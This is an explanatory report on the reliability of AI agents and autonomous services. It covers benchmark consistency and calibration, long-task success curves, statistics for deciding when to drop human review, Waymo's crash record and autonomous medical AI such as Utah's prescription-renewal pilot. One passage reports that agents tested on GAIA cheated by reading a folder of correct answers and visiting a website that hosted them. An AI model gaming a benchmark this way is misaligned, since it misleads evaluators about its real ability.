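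Calibration has improved, but discrimination has not improved consistently. Between the two Flash models, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. The newer model's confidence matches its overall accuracy more closely but is less useful for telling which answers are wrong. Discrimination matters more for a clinic that wants to hand the doubtful cases to a doctor.

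The newest generation of agents also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. But GPT-5.5 did not improve on GPT-5.2 on that benchmark, breaking at least one rule in about 6% of tasks compared with about 5% for GPT-5.2.

Scale seems to help least with consistency. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order matters little for a web search, but in the prescription service it could mean that the agent checks the kidney test only after issuing the drug.

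All these numbers call for caution. Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample, and a difference of a few hundredths may be noise. The researchers used only one software framework per benchmark, and an AI judge that makes mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look better than they would in practice, since developers sometimes need randomness for the best accuracy.

The GAIA scores had a more serious problem, which the researchers fixed for the final version. Agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went to a website that hosted the answers. Other groups now test for this kind of cheating. A GAIA score from a laboratory that hasn't fixed these problems could be too high.

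### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two very different measures of an agent's success over several tries. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k.

Two hypothetical agents with the same 80% accuracy can differ in reliability. The first always solves the same eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two, so its pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs) and its pass^5 (the share solved in all five) are both 80%. The second has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Someone could therefore describe the second agent as nearly perfect by citing pass@5, or as failing two tasks in three by citing pass^5.

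Pass@k is the right measure when something can check the results and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. It does not suit a prescription service, where the first answer takes effect. The clinic would do better with the first agent, because it could identify the two kinds of request that agent gets wrong and send those to a doctor. The second agent could make an error on any request, so the clinic would not know which ones to send.

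Princeton reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model in its study. It gives GPT-5.5 an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench. With 26 tasks, the score can only be that low if the model solved at least five of them in some runs and failed them in others, so its pass@k was at least 19 percentage points higher than its pass^k. A test with a single run per task could have counted any of those five as solved.

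### How errors build up over a long task

An agent usually needs many steps to finish a task, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and errors cannot be corrected, the agent will get through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It will get through 12 steps, a plausible number for a prescription renewal that involves booking a test, about 89% of the time. To get through 100 steps 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

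This calculation underestimates the reliability of an agent that notices and corrects its errors, but overestimates it if an early mistake makes later ones more likely, for instance when the agent writes a wrong dose into its notes and keeps relying on it. Researchers have to run agents on tasks of different lengths to find out how reliable they are in practice.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, does this. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took anything from a few seconds to several hours. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

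p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β (for natural logarithms) describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any chosen success rate:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 10 hours. At 80% success, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. At 99% success, the ratio is 1/99, so the agent would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 6 minutes or less.

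How steeply success falls as tasks get longer differs between models. In early 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 59 minutes and an 80% chance at 15 minutes, a slope of about 1. Late that year it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a slope of roughly 0.6. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from the same season, had a much shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. A model can therefore sometimes complete longer tasks than another without being able to complete longer tasks dependably. METR's estimates are rough, and its range for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20. They are also out of date for the best models, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

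Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like radioactive decay:

p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the same calculation as the step-by-step one, with minutes in place of steps. It is what one would expect if a long task were a series of small ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. The table compares the two models for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. Its last column uses a slope close to that of Opus 4.5.

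| Required success rate | METR's curve, slope 1 | Ord's constant hazard | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 3.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 91 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 17 seconds |

With a slope of 1, METR's curve implies that the risk of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. It therefore predicts a lower success rate than Ord's model on very short tasks and a higher one on very long tasks. On a 40-hour task, it predicts success 20% of the time, whereas Ord's model predicts 6%.

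The models give the same 50% horizon by construction, and their 80% horizons are still fairly close. Their 99% horizons range from 17 seconds to 9 minutes, and the data aren't enough to show which is right. Most of the evidence that determines such a curve comes from tasks the agent sometimes fails, but the 99% horizon depends on rare failures on short tasks. An error in one of those tasks affects the estimate as much as an error by the agent. If 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%. Nearly half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench had errors of some kind.

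Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. With a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1, METR's curve predicts a failure rate of under 0.1% on a task that takes a person half a minute. But the curve leaves out other factors, such as how the task is worded. Rewording a question should hardly change how long it takes a person, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its normal accuracy on GAIA when the questions were reworded. A clinic would therefore have to measure the error rate of its renewal service on renewals.

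### Is unreliability only missing capability?

Rising accuracy may not remove the need for separate work on reliability. A model that is right every time is also consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence, but these guarantees don't extend to a model that still makes mistakes.

Under the consistency formula, an agent with an average accuracy of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is only 0.36, so consistency can still vary widely. At 99% the minimum is 0.96, which leaves little room for inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that agents become consistent as accuracy approaches 100%, but call the argument practically vacuous because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and people keep giving them harder ones.

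Their data support them on the open-ended tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA and an overall consistency of 0.61, and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the model's outcome consistency as 0.60. Another agent in the same table had an accuracy of 68.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.84. The small difference in accuracy doesn't explain the large difference in consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than GPT-5.5, at 52.5%, but more consistent, at 0.73.

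The airline results give the objection more support. On those tasks, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.2, more consistent, better calibrated and less sensitive to wording. A fixed, structured job can go wrong in fewer ways, and a stronger model avoids more of them. Prescription renewal is a job of that kind, so a clinic has some reason to expect better models to be more reliable. It has less reason to expect them to be reliable enough, since the highest accuracy in the table above is 82.1%.

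Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that progress has been uneven partly because developers may have trained for calibration and rule-following. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the companies keep their methods private. If it is true, consistency and discrimination could improve too once developers treat them as targets.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view in February 2026. It describes capabilities as jagged, meaning that leading systems succeed at some very difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. It lists invented information, flawed code and misleading advice among the remaining failures. According to the report, agents are riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. It concludes that existing techniques lower the failure rate,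 but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code. If a prescription service failed unpredictably on one request in ten and nobody checked its work, the clinic could not know in advance which requests would go wrong.

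## How much evidence does it take to run a service without a person?

Whether a clinic should stop having a doctor review its renewals depends on how often the doctor would catch a serious error. Showing that such errors are rare enough can take years of records.

### When removing review pays

Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, p the chance that the system makes a serious error in a case, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L the average loss from an error that takes effect. Removing review saves c per case and adds an expected loss of p × d × L. It pays only if

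p × d × L < c, or p < c / (d × L)

The errors that the reviewer would have missed drop out of the comparison, because they do harm either way.

Suppose a doctor's review costs 5 dollars and catches 60% of serious errors, and each error that gets through causes a loss of 50,000 dollars. Review then breaks even at an error rate of 5 / (0.6 × 50,000), or one serious error in 6,000 requests. If the system makes one in 10,000, review costs 5 dollars per request and prevents only 3 dollars of loss. If it makes one in 2,000, review prevents 15 dollars of loss per request and is well worth keeping.

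The product of p and d is how often the doctor catches a serious error. The clinic can count these catches in its own review log, without knowing p and d separately. In this example, review pays for itself if the doctor catches at least one serious error in every 10,000 requests.

The calculation leaves out several things, starting with who bears the loss. The clinic saves the 5 dollars, but most of the harm falls on the patient. If the clinic expected to pay only a tenth of the loss in compensation, it would save money by dropping review at any error rate below one in 600, which is ten times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted.

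The loss to the operator can also be much larger than the compensation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that each helped to end a driverless-car programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Errors may also happen together. One fault in the system could affect every patient on a particular drug in the same week, but under the rule this is no worse than the same number of errors spread over ten years. Review takes up the doctor's time, delays patients and sometimes overturns a correct decision. But it is also how the clinic finds out about errors, and the clinic can't continue the log without it.

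### How many clean cases are enough

The clinic can only estimate the error rate from the cases it has seen. Suppose it has checked n requests and found no serious errors. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

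p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a service handles n cases without a serious error, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without an error would happen less than 5% of the time. To show that serious errors are rarer than one in 6,000, the clinic needs about 18,000 cases without one. At 200 requests per working day, that would take about 90 working days.

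A service needs far more evidence when its errors are costlier. If each error cost about 830,000 dollars instead of 50,000, the highest acceptable error rate would be one in 100,000 cases. Showing that the service meets this limit would take about 300,000 cases without an error, or six years at the same clinic. If one error occurred, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, and the clinic would need about 470,000 cases in all.

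These figures assume that somebody detects every serious error. If a doctor catches 60% of them, a log with no catches in n cases shows only that p × d is below 3/n. That is still enough to apply the cost rule, which uses p × d. The clinic in the first example would need about 30,000 reviewed requests without a catch to show that review isn't worth its 5 dollars.

A clean record also predicts less than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculate the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing as

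t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count requests instead of hours, a system that has handled 300,000 requests without a failure has only an even chance of handling the next 300,000 without one. Its chance is 95% only for about the next 16,000. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and little from the test.

### Updates and new users

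The 3/n rule applies to one system under one set of conditions. When a supplier replaces the model, the old cases are evidence about a system that the clinic no longer runs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This is harder with learned systems because, as the National Academies warn, small changes to the training data, the model or its configuration can have very large effects on behaviour.

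If the supplier of the prescription service updates its model every three months, the clinic sees about 12,600 requests between updates. Even if the service handles all of them without a serious error, the clinic can conclude only that such errors are rarer than one in 4,200. To show that they are rarer than one in 6,000, the clinic would have to carry over some trust from earlier versions.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much to trust a developer with a good record. If the developer's last n products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good updates, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next update falls short. They think this is probably optimistic, because the formula treats each new product as similar to the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing measure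 of similarity for software.

New users weaken the evidence in much the same way. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to the next. If a renewal service has 300,000 clean cases from young, healthy patients, that record is very little evidence of how it would perform in a nursing home, where patients take many drugs at once.

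### Where testing runs out

For some systems, the required failure rate is so low that no feasible test could confirm it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

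Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Developers fix the faults that show up often first, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

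Running two systems and comparing their answers is of limited help because they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proof, a good development process and combinations of evidence. They concluded that these let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so meeting a billion-to-one target per flight requires a far smaller chance of failure on each input. A system with one input a day needs far fewer test cases to meet the same target. If each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 1.3 years instead of a million.

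Prescription renewal is closer to this exception than to the flight computer. At one request per second, a clinic could replay 300,000 old requests through a new version of the model in three and a half days. The bottleneck is checking the answers, which Butler and Finelli also mention. A doctor who spent a minute on each answer would need 5,000 hours. Replayed cases also come from the past, so they don't test the model on a drug or a record format that the clinic adopts next year.

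### The record of driverless taxis

Detailed records exist for driverless taxis, a real service that runs without a human driver. Before any of them carried paying passengers, the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

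Kalra and Paddock expected that real fleets would have some fatal crashes, so they also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than people. If H is the human rate and λ the rate for the cars, the number of miles for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

For cars that cause 20% fewer deaths, this gives 11 billion miles. For cars that cause 5% fewer, it gives 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of H − λ, which is smaller in this case. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in injuries.

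A large advantage is much easier to demonstrate. The formula is unreliable when very few deaths are expected, but an exact calculation shows that about 580 million miles would probably be enough to demonstrate an 80% reduction in deaths.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but the calculation assumed no deaths and a system that did not change. Waymo approves successive software releases, so its total combines miles driven by many versions.

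Several groups have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. In 2025 the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, and the results appear in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

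| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims against all drivers | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers of the newest cars | 90% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes in police records | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes in police records | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
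| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in police records | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

All of these comparisons concern Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but it can only compare the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

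### How the researchers chose the human drivers

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on which human driving the researchers count. Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It raises the injury figures for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

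Teoh and colleagues had the opposite problem, because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded incidents in car parks and the like, which left 736. Only 22% of those met the standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the incidents that met it, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

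The choice of comparison matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets its taxis use, while Teoh and colleagues averaged the whole urban area. The advantage in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's method and about 76% by theirs. Both figures are large, which is good evidence that the advantage is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

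Waymo's advantage in injuries is also partly due to empty cars. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Small samples also weaken the evidence. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, but Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, which was slightly more than expected at the human rate but too few to tell whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers.

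Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is misleading to compare new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones, because the result may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. The Swiss Re comparison addresses much of this criticism, since Waymo's advantage hardly shrank when the comparison was limited to the newest human-driven cars.

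### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

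At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. That is just enough for a comparison, but a fragile one, because one fatal crash would be a statistically significant difference and two would not. At least one has happened. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the crash still counts because the human figures include crashes regardless of fault.

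### What crash rates leave out

A driverless taxi can fail without crashing. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a copy of a report from The Verge, describes how a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix.

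A single software fault can affect a whole fleet. Waymo recalled its software in May 2025 after its cars hit gates and chains, and again that December after they passed stopped school buses. The company could correct every car with an update, which is an advantage over human drivers. But after each update, it is an open question how much the miles driven on earlier software still count as evidence of safety.

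Waymo's cars also rely on some human help. Teoh and colleagues note that the company uses remote assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance without steering it. The federal database does not distinguish this from remote operation, in which a person controls the car directly, and it lists Waymo's crashes as having no operator. The safety record therefore reflects the work of both the cars and the remote staff, so a company that cut those staff could not assume that its record would stay the same.

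Before each release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough, with the help of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo then uses its crash record to check that judgement, but does not treat the record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### Better than whom?

People who accept all of these figures can still disagree about how safe a driverless service has to be. Some would allow it once it is safer than the average human driver, some want it to match a careful and competent one, and others want it to almost never fail.

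The argument for using the average human driver as the standard is that waiting also does harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can also err by failing to recognise a safer system, which leaves people exposed to the drivers they have now. About 32,700 people died on US roads in 2013. If cars that were 20% safer had done all the driving, about 6,500 of them would have lived, and a regulator who waited for 11 billion test miles would have lost that benefit every year. Waymo also defends the average as the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the present level of safety.

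Teoh and colleagues argue that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a service "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same point in its headline. A careful, sober driver who switches to riding in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver may be less safe. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in collision-avoidance tests, but it cannot do so for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

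A stricter standard also requires more evidence. Alcohol was involved in 41% of the fatal crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures. If the death rate without those crashes were 41% lower, the cars would need about 470 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. This estimate is rough because alcohol did not cause all of those crashes and sober drivers do not drive all of the miles.

The demand for almost no failures comes from fields such as aviation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not extravagant. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Flights are already very safe, so a new computer that failed more often would make passengers worse off.

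Nobody can test whether a system meets such a target. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that prior testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for avionics software. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses claiming to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". A regulator who insists on a billion to one may therefore receive a document that claims this figure but gives little reason to believe it.

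Littlewood and Strigini would not apply the aviation target everywhere. They point out that human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. This seems the most sensible approach to the dispute. The standard should depend on what people would get without the automated service, and that differs between a flight, a taxi ride and an operation.

The alternative to running the prescription service without a person is usually the same AI system with a doctor checking it, which is harder to beat than a doctor alone. Suppose doctors working alone make a serious error in one renewal in 2,000, and the system makes one in 5,000. If a doctor reviews the system's output and catches 60% of its errors, only one renewal in 12,500 has a serious error. With the costs used earlier, the review prevents $6 of loss per request and costs $5, so the clinic should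 keep it. A taxi company has no similarly cheap option, because a supervisor in every car would cost about as much as a driver.

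## Where does medicine let AI act alone?

Medicine lets AI act alone in a few narrow tasks. The best established is screening for diabetic eye disease, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018 without requiring a clinician to read the images. In Europe, software can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist. Utah has agreed to let AI systems renew and start prescriptions, but in October 2026 a doctor still approved each one before it reached a pharmacy.

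| Service | What the AI decides | What happens when it is unsure | Does a person approve each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist | It rejects the photographs and staff take new ones | No |
| Normal chest X-rays | Whether the image is free of abnormalities | A radiologist reads the image | Not if the software reports it as normal |
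| Insulin dosing (UpDoc) | The next dose | It has to stay within a clinician's limits | No |
| Prescription renewal (Doctronic) | Whether to renew an existing prescription | A doctor takes over the case | Yes, as of October 2026 |
| Acne treatment (Nolla Health) | Which cream or gel to prescribe | A doctor takes over the case | Yes, for the first 100 patients |

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

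Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and treatment works best if it starts early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The AI system IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary-care clinic do the check. A staff member with four hours' training takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are good enough. A second algorithm then looks for disease that is "more than mild". If it finds any, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist; otherwise, the next check is due in a year. Its authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease.

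*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 such patients at ten primary-care sites. The team included researchers from IDx, which makes the system. They compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which had better photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scans of retinal thickness.

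Among the 819 patients the researchers could fully analyse, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Both figures beat the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

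The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease. It cleared 581 patients, so about one clean result in 23 was wrong. Few of these errors were urgent, because the system caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. A patient who was wrongly cleared would have another chance to be diagnosed at the next annual check. In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists examining eyes in the usual way detected between 33% and 73% of cases.

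The system gave no result for 33 patients (4%) because the quality of their photographs was too low. Ten of them had the disease, and a clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have missed them all. Withholding a result therefore protects patients only if the clinic follows up with them.

An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in an earlier laboratory test, so the share missed rose from 3% to about 13% in real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons. The reading centre could see signs of disease that were not visible in the system's own photographs, clinic staff took poorer pictures than professionals would have, and the patients were less carefully selected. So part of the drop in detection comes from judging the system against a stricter standard, and its own performance may have fallen less than the two figures suggest.

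The trial also showed that a system built for one task can miss signs of other diseases. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. Its makers never designed it to look for glaucoma, so this was not a failure of the system. But a patient who is told that the eye check was clear may not know that it didn't cover glaucoma.

Later studies tested each system and camera separately. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version for a cheaper, handheld camera, which takes one image per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Its manufacturer paid for a separate study at eight primary-care sites in 2023, with FDA input on the design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies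 of a competing system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. A third system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral across 30,405 screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR. Wide use doesn't automatically produce evidence, though. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes continual feedback, so the system's misses become known only when patients return.

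### Normal chest X-rays and insulin doses

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes a report by itself only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal. A radiologist reads all the other X-rays.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, whereas radiologists had flagged about 72% in their original reports. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it would have reduced radiologists' reading by less than a tenth.

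Those figures also show why sensitivity alone can mislead. Ten of the 130 images the software cleared were abnormal, or about one in 13. The proportion is high because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. If only 10% of the images had been abnormal, the same software would have been wrong on one cleared image in 300. Before leaving cleared images unread, a clinic would need to know what share of its own images are abnormal.

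UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. Finding the right dose usually takes several small changes, and patients may wait weeks for an appointment between them. A clinician prescribes the insulin and sets limits, and UpDoc changes the dose within those limits.

Nayak and colleagues tested a voice assistant of this kind at Stanford in a 2023 *JAMA Network Open* study. The 16 patients who used it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the 16 who received ordinary care had not reached theirs after eight weeks. That is a large benefit, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 16 patients using the assistant had suffered a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the true rate could have been as high as 17%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the clinician's limits, which cap the size of any mistake.

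LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Clinician's Veto* that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. UpDoc's clearance is consistent with this because a clinician still decides that the patient should take insulin. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm used laboratory results to prescribe a drug that suppresses the immune system after a transplant, and the prescription went ahead unless a physician vetoed it.

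### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah's pilot closely resembles the hypothetical prescription service. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency to suspend particular state rules for one product from one company, up to 12 months at a time. It signed its first medical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a New York start-up, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

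Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The list of drugs it could renew initially had about 190 common drugs, and Utah has since removed two, butalbital and flecainide. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

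The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lays out the steps. The patient proves their identity through an outside company and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and whether the medicine is still working.

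If the AI is unsure because the case is medically complex or the information conflicts, a doctor takes over. If it can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it tells the patient it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. This protects against fraud, but a patient with a smudged label and two tablets left may need a doctor more than technical support.

The state planned to withdraw human review in stages, and it later used a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments.

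| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Two doctors approve every prescription, for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | The AI sends the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards | The AI sends the prescription and doctors review it within a week, for the next 400 patients |
| 3 | Clinicians review a random sample | Doctors review at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

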